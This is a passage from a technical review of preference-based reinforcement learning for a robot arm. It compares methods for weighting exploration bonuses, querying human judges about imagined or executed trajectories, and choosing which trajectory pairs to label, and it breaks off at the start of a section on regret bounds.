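A fixed weight is hard to choose, because disagreement shrinks as data accumulate and because its size differs between tasks. UBP2 takes its tuning rule from Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, a method for ordinary reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. They require the current policy to explore at least as much as a *target policy*, a copy that follows the current policy with a delay. As a constraint on the expected information gain $I$ from an action, this reads

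$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[I(s,a)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\pi}\big[I(s,a)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\bar\pi$ the target. The weight on the bonus acts as a penalty for breaking the constraint: it goes up while the current policy explores too little and comes down while it explores more than it has to. The delayed copy gives the agent a moving standard, which it needs because no fixed amount of information gain would suit every task and every stage of training.

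Nabail and colleagues apply the rule to each of their three weights separately. Each weight minimises

$$L(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\log\lambda\,\big(\sigma(s,\pi(s)) - \sigma(s,\bar\pi(s))\big)\big]$$

over states drawn from the stored data. If the current policy's actions are less uncertain than the target's, the bracket is negative and the loss falls as $\lambda$ rises, so the weight goes up. If they are more uncertain, the weight goes down. Suppose all three weights stand at 0.375 and each update moves $\log\lambda$ by 0.1 times the difference:

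| | Current policy | Target policy | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward disagreement | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.386 (up) |
| Dynamics disagreement | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.368 (down) |
| Value disagreement | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.375 (unchanged) |

When the policy stops changing, the target catches up with it, the differences vanish, and the weights settle at values that need not be zero. Late in training, the bonuses fade mainly because the disagreement shrinks.

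Sukhija and colleagues compared their rule with two others on simulated control tasks. They made exploration hard by penalizing large actions, so that the agent could easily settle into doing nothing. A fixed weight did poorly. A rule that required the exploring policy to earn at least as much task reward as a purely greedy one also did poorly, because it quickly drove the weight to zero. Their rule did best, and it succeeded at swinging up a pendulum within 10,000 steps.

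That evidence may not carry over fully to UBP2. In MaxInfoRL the policy is trained to collect the bonus, so a higher weight pushes that policy towards uncertain actions until it meets the constraint. In UBP2 the weights enter the planner's score, and the learned policy's loss contains no uncertainty term. If $\pi$ in the tuning loss is the learned policy, as the notation suggests, a higher weight affects it only indirectly, through the data that the planner collects. The weights would then keep rising if the policy grew steadily more confident than its delayed copy. That might even help by keeping the bonuses from fading too early. The ablations of Nabail and colleagues switch off individual bonuses but include no run with fixed weights, so they don't show whether the evidence carries over.

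### Training the models

After each step the agent updates its models on stored data by minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = \alpha_c L_{\text{cons}} + \alpha_r L_{\text{pref}} + \alpha_v L_{\text{val}}$$

The first, the consistency loss, trains the dynamics. Each member starts from a stored state, receives the actions that the arm took next, and predicts the following $H$ states, using each predicted state as input for the next prediction. The loss is the average squared distance between the predicted and recorded states. This trains each member to predict from its own earlier predictions, as it will during planning.

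The preference loss is the cross-entropy loss for the judge's answers, computed for each reward member separately. The value loss compares each value network $q_j$ with a target that adds the predicted reward to the estimated value of the next state:

$$L_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{HE}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\sum_{j=1}^{E}\big(q_j(\hat s_t,a_t)-y_t\big)^2, \qquad y_t = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,q_{\text{target}}\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

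$E$ is the number of value networks. If the predicted reward for a pull is 0.3 and the next state has value 6.0, the target with $\gamma = 0.99$ is 6.24, and a network that outputs 5.9 has a squared error of about 0.12. The networks take the imagined state $\hat s_t$ as input, but the target is computed from the recorded state, so they learn to give sensible values even when the dynamics model is slightly off.

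The stored data contain no rewards. The agent computes them from the current reward model at every update, so when the judge's new answers change the reward model, the value targets for old trajectories change too.

A separate loss trains the learned policy to choose actions of high value in imagined rollouts, with some added randomness:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\bar q(\hat s_t,\pi(\hat s_t)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)\big)$$

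where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. Neither this loss nor the value targets contain a bonus for uncertainty. The policy that takes over when the labels run out is therefore not optimistic, and it benefits from the planner's optimism only through the data and the labels that the planner made possible.

After the switch, the reward model keeps training, but on a fixed set of answers. If it still assigns too much reward to a jerky way of pulling the handle by then, the policy can optimize that motion for half a million steps without any judge seeing it.

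### Asking about imagined trajectories

UBP2 uses its dynamics model to choose actions, but it shows the judge only segments that the arm has performed. A dynamics model can also generate the queries. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called MoP-RL, whose planner also uses the cross-entropy method. MoP-RL draws its queries from rollouts that the search would otherwise discard. At one random moment in each episode, the agent saves some trajectories from every round of the search, from poor ones in the early rounds to elites in the last. It then asks the judge about the pairs with the highest expected information gain. The earlier trajectories help because the final elites look much alike, and a judge would struggle to rank them. The final round shows the judge the behavior that the current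 reward model scores highest, so the judge can object before the robot has done much of it.

MoP-RL learns its dynamics model beforehand, from 1,000 to 5,000 trajectories of random or novelty-seeking behaviour, and does not update it afterwards. It can also use demonstrations, even mediocre ones. The agent trains a policy to imitate them, runs that policy in the dynamics model with various amounts of random noise, and assumes that less noise means better behaviour. This produces ranked pairs of trajectories without querying a judge or running a robot.

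In a simple maze with 60 queries, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training trajectories, or after 18 with two demonstrations. PEBBLE, a model-free preference-based method, needed 200 trajectories. On a simulated task in which a robot scratches a person's itch, MoP-RL scored −26.9 after 8 trajectories, while PEBBLE scored −46.1 after 100.

These counts leave out the data for the dynamics model. In the simple maze, MoP-RL used 1,000 trajectories for that model and PEBBLE used 150 for its own preliminary exploration, which brings the totals to 1,030 for MoP-RL and 350 for PEBBLE. On the itch task, the totals are 2,508 and 250. MoP-RL needed fewer trajectories in total only in an image-based version of the maze, where it succeeded in 25% of trials (69% with ten demonstrations) after 2,800 trajectories, while PEBBLE succeeded in none after 8,300. Liu and colleagues respond that one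 dynamics model can serve many users. If PEBBLE started from scratch for each user of the simple maze, MoP-RL would need fewer trajectories in total from the fourth user on. Nabail and colleagues count differently, because UBP2 starts with no data and learns its dynamics during the run.

ReQueST, from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, goes further and composes behaviour for the sole purpose of asking about it. The user does not compare pairs but marks each imagined transition as good, unsafe or neutral. The agent searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

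$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under a learned model of the environment, and $J$ measures how useful a label would be. UBP2 adds reward and uncertainty into one score. ReQueST instead composes a separate query for each of four aims: high disagreement between reward models, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and novelty. The queries with high predicted reward expose behaviour that the reward model overrates, and those with low predicted reward collect examples of danger. The weight $\lambda$, unrelated to UBP2's weights, keeps the query realistic.

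In the main test, an agent moved around a square that had a goal in one region and a trap in another. It trained from a corner far from the trap and then had to start from the corner next to the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without entering one, and its agent never fell into the trap. Agents that asked for feedback only on real trajectories from the training corner never learned about the trap and failed in 75% of trials.

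Reddy and colleagues acknowledged that they designed this task to favour invented queries. They supplied the dynamics instead of learning them, and with $\lambda = 0$ a query could place the agent anywhere on the map in one step. When they tested the same agents from the training corner, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. An image-based car-racing game provides stronger evidence, because ReQueST outperformed the other methods even though the training and test conditions were the same, mainly through queries about driving off the road. However, freely composed queries in that game were incomprehensible even with a high weight on realism, so the researchers had to start each query from a real image and keep it within what the model could predict.

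All the users in these experiments were programs. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later used people and a 3D environment, and found that ReQueST could train an agent with about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically requires. It left real robots to future work.

### Should a planner seek or avoid uncertain dynamics?

UBP2 adds a bonus for uncertain dynamics because the arm can collect new data to reduce that uncertainty. This isn't possible when a policy must be learned from existing data, such as a treatment policy learned from a hospital's old patient records. For such cases, *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) proposed Sim-OPRL, which learns a dynamics ensemble from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and asks experts about simulated ones. Sim-OPRL penalizes uncertain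 dynamics but still uses an optimistic estimate of the reward.

The optimism works through the members of the reward ensemble. For each member $\hat r_i$, the agent finds the policy that would be best if that member were right, minus a penalty for uncertain dynamics:

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \hat r_i(s_t,a_t) - \lambda_T\,u_T(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $u_T$ is the disagreement of the dynamics ensemble. It then runs these policies in the learned model and shows the expert the pair of trajectories about which the reward members disagree most. Each trajectory in the pair is therefore the best behaviour according to some reward that the answers so far allow. When the labels run out, the final policy maximises the average predicted reward minus penalties for both kinds of uncertainty.

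Suppose one member of the reward ensemble rates plan A for the drawer at 8.1 and plan B, hooking the handle, at 8.3. Subtracting the dynamics disagreement with a weight of 1 leaves 7.9 for plan A and 7.7 for plan B, so the agent would not ask about plan B based on this member's scores. The penalty is sensible when the agent can never test how the drawer responds. Even if the expert liked the trajectory the model predicted, the agent could not rely on it happening.

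Pace and colleagues counted the labels that each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared Sim-OPRL with the approach of Shin and colleagues, which draws pairs from the recorded trajectories (here by disagreement), and with PbOP, an algorithm that may run new trajectories in the real environment:

| Task | Recorded trajectories | Imagined (Sim-OPRL) | New real ones (PbOP) |
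|---|---|---|---|
| Small illustrative problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment (simulated) | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Queries built from imagined trajectories needed about 25% to 90% fewer labels than queries built from recorded ones. Pace and colleagues attribute this to asking about behaviour that might be optimal, whereas the rival method reduces uncertainty about the reward in general. On the small illustrative problem, removing the penalty for uncertain dynamics from either the queries or the final policy lowered performance.

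The agent needs more labels when its dynamics model is poor. If model error alone lowers return by $\varepsilon_T$ and the goal is to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return, the number of labels needed in the analysis grows as $1/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2$. To come within 20 points, the agent needs four times as many labels with a model that lowers return by 15 points as with one that lowers it by 10.

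### What imagined and executed queries risk

| Method | Source of the dynamics model | Treatment of uncertain dynamics | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBP2 | Learned during the run | Seeks them | Executed segments |
| MoP-RL | Learned beforehand | No term for disagreement; a separate bonus for novel states | Imagined rollouts from the planner |
| ReQueST | Learned beforehand, or given | Optional weight on realism | Imagined transitions, labelled singly |
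| Sim-OPRL | Learned from fixed records | Avoids them | Imagined rollouts |

An imagined query requires no environment steps, and it can show a disaster that never took place. However, the judge may rate something impossible. Suppose the dynamics model wrongly predicts that a light touch opens the drawer. The judge sees the drawer open and correctly prefers that segment. The reward model then learns to assign high reward to an open drawer, which is harmless, but it may also learn to reward light touches, since those appear in the preferred segments. A judge who sees only imagined segments never finds out that a light touch doesn't open the real drawer.

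The judge's answers are an inefficient way to correct such errors. *RENEW* (2026) trained dynamics models on preferences between predicted outcomes, and the plain version needed about a million labels to match what a model learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. A more careful version used 1,600 labels to reduce the errors of a model that already had ordinary training. If the robot can move, pulling the real handle a few times would usually take less effort.

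When queries use executed segments, the judge sees only what really happened, and the same steps also train the dynamics model. However, the agent must act before anyone can tell it not to. UBP2's optimism makes the planner favour plan B because nobody has judged it, so if hooking the handle breaks the drawer, that damage becomes more likely. The judge also never sees the plans that the search rejects, even though they might have been informative.

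With UBP2's executed queries, disagreement about the reward can also fall only after the next batch of labels, up to 2,500 steps later, and only if that batch contains a relevant segment. Until then, the planner can keep steering the arm back to the same pull, whose reward is still uncertain, and collect the same bonus each time. An imagined query could resolve the disagreement before the arm moved.

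None of these experiments isolates the effect of querying imagined rather than executed trajectories. The closest is the comparison between Sim-OPRL and PbOP, in which PbOP, using executed trajectories, needed fewer labels on four tasks and tied on the fifth. But PbOP also kept improving its dynamics model, so part of its advantage may come from more accurate predictions rather than more informative queries.

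## Which pairs of trajectories are worth showing to a human?

Ten thousand stored segments form about 50 million pairs, and in the drawer task the judge sees 25 pairs at a time. The agent therefore ranks pairs by an acquisition function, a score it can compute before the judge answers. The simplest scores use only the reward ensemble's predicted answers. Others also account for whether an answer could change what the arm does.

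### Scores based on the predicted answer

For a given pair, each of the $M$ reward members predicts a probability $p_m$ that the judge will prefer the first segment. Let $\bar p$ be the average of these probabilities. *Disagreement* is their standard deviation:

$$\sigma_p = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2}$$

*Entropy* measures how close the average prediction is to a coin toss:

$$h(\bar p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

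The entropy of the ensemble's mean preference probability $\bar p$ is 1 bit at $\bar p = 0.5$ and 0 when $\bar p$ is 0 or 1. High entropy can mean that the members' predictions conflict or that they are all close to 0.5.

*Information gain* tells these cases apart by subtracting the members' own average entropy:

$$I = h(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m h(p_m)$$

This is the same subtraction as in the divergence between reward predictions, but it needs no approximation here because the answer has only two possible values. Suppose four ensemble members predict a 0.9 probability that the judge prefers the first segment, the fifth predicts 0.2, and the agent assigns each member a 20% probability of being right. The overall probability that the judge prefers the first segment is then 0.76. The fifth member's probability of being right drops to 5% if the judge prefers the first segment and rises to 67%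 if the judge prefers the second. Averaged over both answers, the uncertainty about which member is right falls by 0.28 bits.

*Volume removal* is an older rule from robotics. The agent weights every candidate reward by how well it predicted past answers, and each new answer shrinks these weights. If the agent expected an answer with probability $\bar p$, a fraction $\bar p$ of the total weight survives it. The expected loss of weight is then

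$$1-\bar p^2-(1-\bar p)^2 = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

The volume removal score depends only on the average prediction and peaks when that prediction is 0.5, so a pair of identical segments gets the highest possible score. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) found that volume removal often got stuck.

UBP2 uses an *optimistic score*, the average prediction plus the disagreement:

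$$\text{score} = \bar p+\sigma_p$$

Here is how four of these scores rate four pairs from the drawer task, with five members:

| Pair | Predictions | Disagreement | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the drawer vs waving | all 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Waving vs much the same waving | all 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Easing the drawer open vs yanking it | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
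| Gripping from above vs from the side | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Ranking by entropy puts the pair showing two kinds of waving equal with the pair showing two grips, and both above easing versus yanking, although a label on the waving pair would teach the agent nothing. Ranking by disagreement or by information gain puts easing versus yanking first.

Those two scores can also rank pairs differently. If two members predict 0.6 and 0.4, their disagreement is 0.10 and the information gain is 0.03 bits. If they predict 0.99 and 0.83, the disagreement falls to 0.08 but the information gain rises to 0.07 bits. The judge's answers are less random when one segment is clearly better, so a single answer gives more evidence about which prediction was right.

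### What UBP2's score rewards

The algorithm that Nabail and colleagues print does not match their description of the score, which they say favours pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty about the reward. The probability $\bar p$ depends on the difference between the two segments' rewards, not on their level. Two excellent ways of opening the drawer therefore get an average prediction of 0.5, while a poor segment paired with a terrible one can get 0.99.

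As a result, a pair whose label the ensemble predicts confidently can outrank one on which its members disagree. Opening versus waving scores 0.99, compared with 0.68 for the two grips. Even a pair for which half the members predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1 scores only 0.90, though its label would provide 0.53 bits of information.

The score also depends on the order of the segments. If the yanking segment comes first, the predictions become 0.1 four times and 0.8 once, and the score drops from 1.04 to 0.52. The judge would answer the same question and give the same information, but the pair now ranks below the two grips. An implementation could prevent this by scoring each pair in both orders. If it keeps the higher score, pairs with confident predictions still rank high. If it takes the average, $\bar p$ cancels and the score becomes $0.5+\sigma_p$, which ranks pairs exactly as plain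 disagreement does. To favour high predicted reward, the score would need a term for the total reward of the two segments.

The score still did well in experiments. When Nabail and colleagues removed it but kept the optimistic planner, average success over ten tasks fell from 76% to 69%, with a drop on every task. Selecting queries by the score also beat selecting them by disagreement or entropy on difficult tasks.

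One possible reason is that a high $\bar p$ usually means the first segment looks good, so the labelled pairs contain more successful behaviour than random ones would. Another possible reason is that the score can expose mistakes that all members share. If every member wrongly predicts a 0.99 probability that a segment is preferred because the gripper is low, disagreement and information gain are both zero, but the pair still gets a high optimistic score and goes to the judge. If the judge then prefers the other segment, that label adds 4.6 to the loss. The experiments don't test either explanation. The comparison with disagreement may also reflect the candidate pool, because UBP2 ranks pairs from all stored recordings, whereas Nabail and colleagues describe earlier methods as choosing from small local batches.

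### Learning the reward or learning what to do

Information gain as defined above treats every difference between candidate rewards as worth resolving, including differences that have no effect on the best policy.

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) show that many different reward weights lead to practically the same driving in a simulated task. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance to another car, so learning the reward means learning the weights. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights and computed the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over their range, but the errors in the resulting paths took only a few distinct values.

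Lindner and colleagues give a smaller example. A robot has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Walls leave it with two routes worth considering. Both pass the cherry, neither reaches the pear, and they differ only in whether the robot brings the apple or the corn. The robot therefore only needs to ask about the apple and the corn to choose a route, although it would have to ask about all four foods to learn all the rewards.

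### Asking about rival best behaviours

The method of Wilde and colleagues asks the user to compare the best trajectories under two rival rewards. It chooses the rivals for which a mistake would cost most. In the form that Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) give in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, the score is

$$P(A)\,P(B)\,\big[R_A(\xi_A)-R_A(\xi_B)+R_B(\xi_B)-R_B(\xi_A)\big]$$

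$P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the current probabilities of rewards $A$ and $B$, and $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the trajectories that maximise those rewards. The bracket is the sum of what the user loses if $A$ is right but the robot acts on $B$ and what the user loses in the reverse case.

Suppose one candidate reward for the drawer is higher for fast trajectories and has probability 0.25, while another is higher for gentle ones and has probability 0.15. The fast trajectory earns 9 under the speed reward and 2 under the gentleness reward, while the gentle trajectory earns 3 and 8. Choosing the wrong trajectory loses 6 under either reward, so the pair's score is $0.25 \times 0.15 \times (6 + 6) = 0.45$. Two other candidates have probability 0.3 each, but their best trajectories are so similar that the losses are only 0.5 and 0.4, and the score is $0.3 \times 0.3 \times (0.5 + 0.4) \approx 0.08$. The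 agent therefore shows the human the fast and gentle trajectories, even though each of the other two rewards is more likely to be right.

Wilde and colleagues compared this regret rule with one that maximises information about the weights. They ran each of three tasks 200 times with simulated users and ten queries. On the original driving task, the rules did about equally well, although the information rule estimated the weights more accurately. With more features to learn, the regret rule did better. By the eighth query, three quarters of its runs had almost no path error. The worst quarter of the information rule's runs still had errors of up to about 20% after ten queries. On a navigation task with 19 weights, neither rule learned the weights well, but the regret rule found the best path in nearly every run after five queries.

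The regret rule chose among pairs of optimal paths, and on the driving tasks the information rule chose among pairs of random ones. The choice of paths doesn't seem to explain the result, since giving the information rule optimal paths made no difference on the driving tasks, and both rules used the same paths for navigation.

The query need not consist of the rival trajectories themselves. Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), the method of Lindner and colleagues, first finds the two plausible policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ whose difference in return $G$ is most uncertain. It then picks whichever query $q$, with its unknown answer $y$, says most about that difference:

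$$\pi_1,\pi_2=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\big), \qquad q^*=\arg\max_q I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,(q,y)\big)$$

$H$ is entropy and $I$ is information gain. When the agent's beliefs about the reward are Gaussian, it can work with variances. In the food example, suppose its beliefs about the apple and the corn are independent, each with a variance of 4. The difference between the routes then has a variance of 8. An exact answer about the apple cuts this to 4, while an answer about the cherry leaves it at 8, however uncertain the agent was about the cherry.

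The agent could instead try to learn which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues reject this because a probability distribution over all policies is intractable, and because it doesn't matter which of two policies is better if their returns are nearly equal. They get a short list of policies by *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent repeatedly draws a reward function at random from its current beliefs and finds a good policy for it.

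IDRL's advantage was largest where much of the reachable space was irrelevant. In two simulated corridors, a robot had to move forward and stop at a goal, and a program rated clips of its behaviour with a number. After 20 ratings, the regret of the learned policy was:

| Rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
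| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the whole reward did no better than choosing them at random. It spread queries along the entire corridor, while IDRL began with clips near the start and moved farther along as the policy improved. On the driving task, where the user compared trajectories, IDRL did only slightly better than plain information gain.

### Value functions instead of explicit policies

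Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, pursue the same aim with a fixed set of recorded trajectories. They train several reward models and then a separate value function $V_i$ for each. The agent selects the pair of trajectories and the two value functions that maximise

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

This is how much two members differ about the gap between the trajectories. Suppose one member values pulling the handle at 9 and hovering at 4, while another gives 5 and 6. The first member's value is higher by 4 for the pull and lower by 2 for the hover, so the score is $|4-(-2)|=6$, and a label would show which member has the order right. If the members instead give 9 and 8 for the pull and 5 and 4 for the hover, the score is $|1-1|=0$. They disagree about both values, but only by a constant offset, which no comparison could reveal.

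Yang and colleagues allowed each method ten queries, answered by a program, on ten robot-arm tasks. OPRIDE scored 65 on average, IDRL 57, and a method that selects queries by disagreement between reward models 30. OPRIDE also plans less far ahead wherever its value functions disagree, which protects the final policy from overestimated rewards, so its lead over IDRL may come partly from that change.

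An ablation on seven tasks used the shorter planning in every run, so that only the query rule varied. Random queries averaged 58, disagreement 57 and OPRIDE's rule 83. Much of OPRIDE's gain over random queries came from peg insertion and sweeping, where scores rose from 14 and 29 to 79 on both tasks. The other five tasks improved by about 13 points on average.

The theory behind OPRIDE restricts queries to policies that could be optimal, but the practical rule considers any two trajectories in the data and relies on the value functions to identify the pairs that matter. A pair of poor trajectories can still rank first if two ensemble members disagree strongly about them.

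UBP2 couldn't simply adopt this score for its own value ensemble, because its value networks largely average out the differences between reward models.

### When someone will reuse the reward

Rules that focus on finding the best policy need fewer labels because they leave parts of the reward unlearned, which can be a problem if the task changes. For example, a robot that never asked about a pear because a wall blocked it will not know whether to go for the pear once the wall is removed. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that has to work in other environments.

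Wilde and colleagues' experiments give mixed evidence on whether weights that produce a good path in one situation also do so in others. In the driving task, they usually did. The path error in one traffic situation had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error in new ones, while the error in the weights had a correlation of 0.28 with the new path error. In the navigation task, neither error predicted how well the robot would do between a new start and goal. The features in that task were particular areas of the building, and the robot had learned nothing about areas its first route didn't pass through.

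Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide which differences matter. The designer supplies a function $f(R,R')$ that is high when two rewards agree in the desired respect, for instance when they rank a given set of trajectories alike. The agent chooses the query after which two rewards drawn from its beliefs should agree most:

$$\arg\max_Q \sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{R,R'}\big[P(q\mid Q,R)\,P(q\mid Q,R')\,f(R,R')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[P(q\mid Q,R)\big]}$$

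The sum is over the possible answers $q$ to query $Q$. Dividing by the probability of each answer turns the agent's current beliefs into the beliefs it would have after that answer, so the agent doesn't need to recompute them for every candidate query.

Suppose the agent finds three rewards equally likely. Rewards 1 and 2 both lead it to ease the drawer open, and reward 3 leads it to yank. Set $f$ to 0 if two rewards lead to the same behaviour and to −1 if they don't. The score, with its sign reversed, is then the chance that two rewards drawn at random lead to different behaviour, which is 0.44 before the next query. The agent can ask one of two questions:

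| | Question about a harmless detail | Question about easing or yanking |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of rewards 1, 2 and 3 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 |
| Information gain about the reward | 0.48 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Chance of different behaviour after the answer | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Information gain selects the question about the harmless detail, which separates rewards 1 and 2 but leaves the probability of reward 3 unchanged. Ellis and colleagues' score selects the question about yanking. Information gain is a special case of their framework, with an $f$ that gives credit for certainty about every parameter.

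They tested three choices of $f$ in simulation. In one test, the agent used one make of robot arm to learn where a person wants a feeding robot to hold the spoon, then had to apply the learned reward to a different make. The other two tests used artificial data and comments from two online forums. The new scores beat information gain in all three tests, by up to 85%.

Each test required the reward to transfer to a new setting, and $f$ could account for that setting, while information gain about the parameters could not. Part of the advantage therefore comes from knowing where the reward will be used. Ellis and colleagues also measured how well the learned rewards matched the true ones, not how well a robot acted on them, so the results don't show whether their method would beat maximum regret or IDRL at finding a good policy.

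### The cost of candidate policies

The agent has to know the rival best behaviours before it can ask about them, and finding a good policy for even one reward can take hours. Wilde and colleagues computed the best paths for 200 sets of weights in advance. This works for a car on a short stretch of road, but in the navigation task they had to repeat it for each start and goal. Ellis and colleagues say the main practical problem with maximum regret is that it requires optimising a trajectory for any given reward. Their own method avoids this optimisation if $f$ compares rewards directly.

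For the swimming robot in the corridor, IDRL took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for simpler rules. Much of that time was spent updating the candidate policies. When the agent computed them only once, at the start, the run took about 20 hours. Regret rose from 2.4 to 7.6, which was still below the 11.8 for random queries.

To use IDRL with neural networks, Lindner and colleagues trained three extra policies alongside the main one. On eight standard simulated robots, with 1,400 comparisons each, IDRL learned faster on average than random queries or queries chosen by information gain, but took about 80 hours per run instead of 20. It did worse than random queries on a few of the robots, including a running one.

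OPRIDE needs a value function for each reward model and updates them after every answer. To save computation in training, its reward models share all their layers except the last. This probably makes them less likely to disagree, since they all base their predictions on the same features.

Whether this extra computing is worthwhile depends on who or what labels the pairs. Sixty more hours on one graphics card may be justified if they save a surgeon an afternoon, but not if a program supplies the labels.

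### Choosing a batch

The scores above are computed for one pair at a time, but retraining the models after every answer is slow and would make a person wait between questions. UBP2 therefore submits 12 to 50 pairs at once, depending on the task. It takes the pairs with the highest scores and has no term for diversity.

The highest-scoring pairs can be nearly identical. Two ten-step segments that start one step apart share nine steps, so if easing versus yanking gets the top score, many slightly shifted copies of it will score almost as high. If such copies fill a batch of 25, their individual information gains of 0.28 bits add up to 6.9 bits, but together they can only settle whether the dissenting member is right, which provides at most 0.72 bits. A second copy still adds 0.16 bits and a third adds 0.10 if the judge's errors are independent. Further copies add almost nothing if the judge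 never errs or simply repeats the earlier answer.

To avoid this, the agent can build the batch one pair at a time, each time adding the pair that most increases the information in the batch as a whole. The computation grows quickly with batch size. A batch of 25 pairs has over 33 million possible combinations of answers, so in practice the agent has to estimate the gain from samples. A method that needs less computation takes a few hundred high-scoring pairs, groups similar ones and submits one from each group. This covers more kinds of behaviour but may include pairs that are merely unusual.

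Diversity matters most when labels are few. The drawer task has 200 batches, so the agent can make up for a repetitive batch in the next one. The door-closing task has only about 42 batches, and a method limited to ten queries in total must avoid any repetition.

### Pairs far from the current policy

A pair can also be informative about the reward but irrelevant to what the arm currently does, a problem researchers call *query–policy misalignment*. Suppose the arm has learned to hold the handle and must now learn how hard to pull. The members of the reward ensemble may disagree more about two odd waving motions from early in training than about two strengths of pull. Ranking the waving motions improves the reward model for behavior the arm no longer produces, so the next policy update gains little.

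UBP2's large pool of candidates makes this more likely. Nabail and colleagues rank pairs from the whole store of recordings to avoid missing an informative one. But after 400,000 steps, the latest 2,500 make up only 0.6% of the store. If the agent draws candidate segments evenly from all recordings, about one pair in 80 contains a recent segment, and about one in 25,000 contains two. The optimistic score may partly compensate, because it gives a high rank to pairs that compare a recent success with early waving, but the judge's answer to those pairs is already predictable.

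Drawing candidates only from recent behaviour, the obvious remedy, can exclude alternatives the judge would accept. If the arm always eases the drawer open, the judge never sees it yank the drawer and so can't indicate that yanking would be fine. The reward model may also become accurate only around the current policy, and then give the arm wrong rewards as soon as the policy changes.

IDRL draws segments from the current policy and from a set of candidate policies, each of which is optimal under a reward function that remains plausible. When Lindner and colleagues left out the candidates' segments, performance usually fell, though it improved on the standard swimming robot. UBP2 could do something similar without extra work, because its planner already steers the arm towards behaviour with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Its recent recordings should therefore contain more of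 these candidate behaviours than those of an agent that only exploits.

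## What do the regret theorems for optimistic planners guarantee?

An optimistic planner will sometimes hook the drawer handle from above when the practised pull would have earned more reward. Regret is the total reward lost through such choices. Nabail and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, UBP2's regret is sublinear, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Their proof builds on work on two earlier planners that learned the dynamics but were given the reward function. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) introduced H-UCRL, and *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler planner.

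### How hard a function is to learn

The theorems model the dynamics and the reward as Gaussian processes, each with a kernel $k(x,x')$ whose input $x$ is a state-action pair. They assume that each true function has norm at most $B$ in its kernel's function space (a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*). The norm measures how sharply a function varies, in a sense that depends on the kernel.

Some kernels allow functions that take far more data to learn than others. The *maximum information gain* puts a number on this:

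$$\Gamma_M = \max_{|A|\le M}\ \tfrac12 \ln\det\big(I+\sigma^{-2}K_A\big)$$

Here $A$ is a set of up to $M$ inputs, $K_A$ lists the similarities among them, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. $\Gamma_M$ is the most information $M$ noisy readings can give about the function, whatever the choice of inputs.

With a noise variance of 0.1 and $k(x,x)=1$, one reading of a pull on the handle gives an information gain of 1.20. A second reading of the same pull adds only 0.32, because the first removed most of the uncertainty, while a reading of an unrelated pull adds another 1.20. If no pull resembled any other, $\Gamma_M$ would grow in proportion to $M$ and the agent could never generalise. Under a smooth kernel, most new pulls resemble old ones, so $\Gamma_M$ grows slowly.

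### The two bounds

The finite-horizon theorem counts only the return over $H$ steps and leaves the terminal value out of the planning score. After $N$ episodes, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

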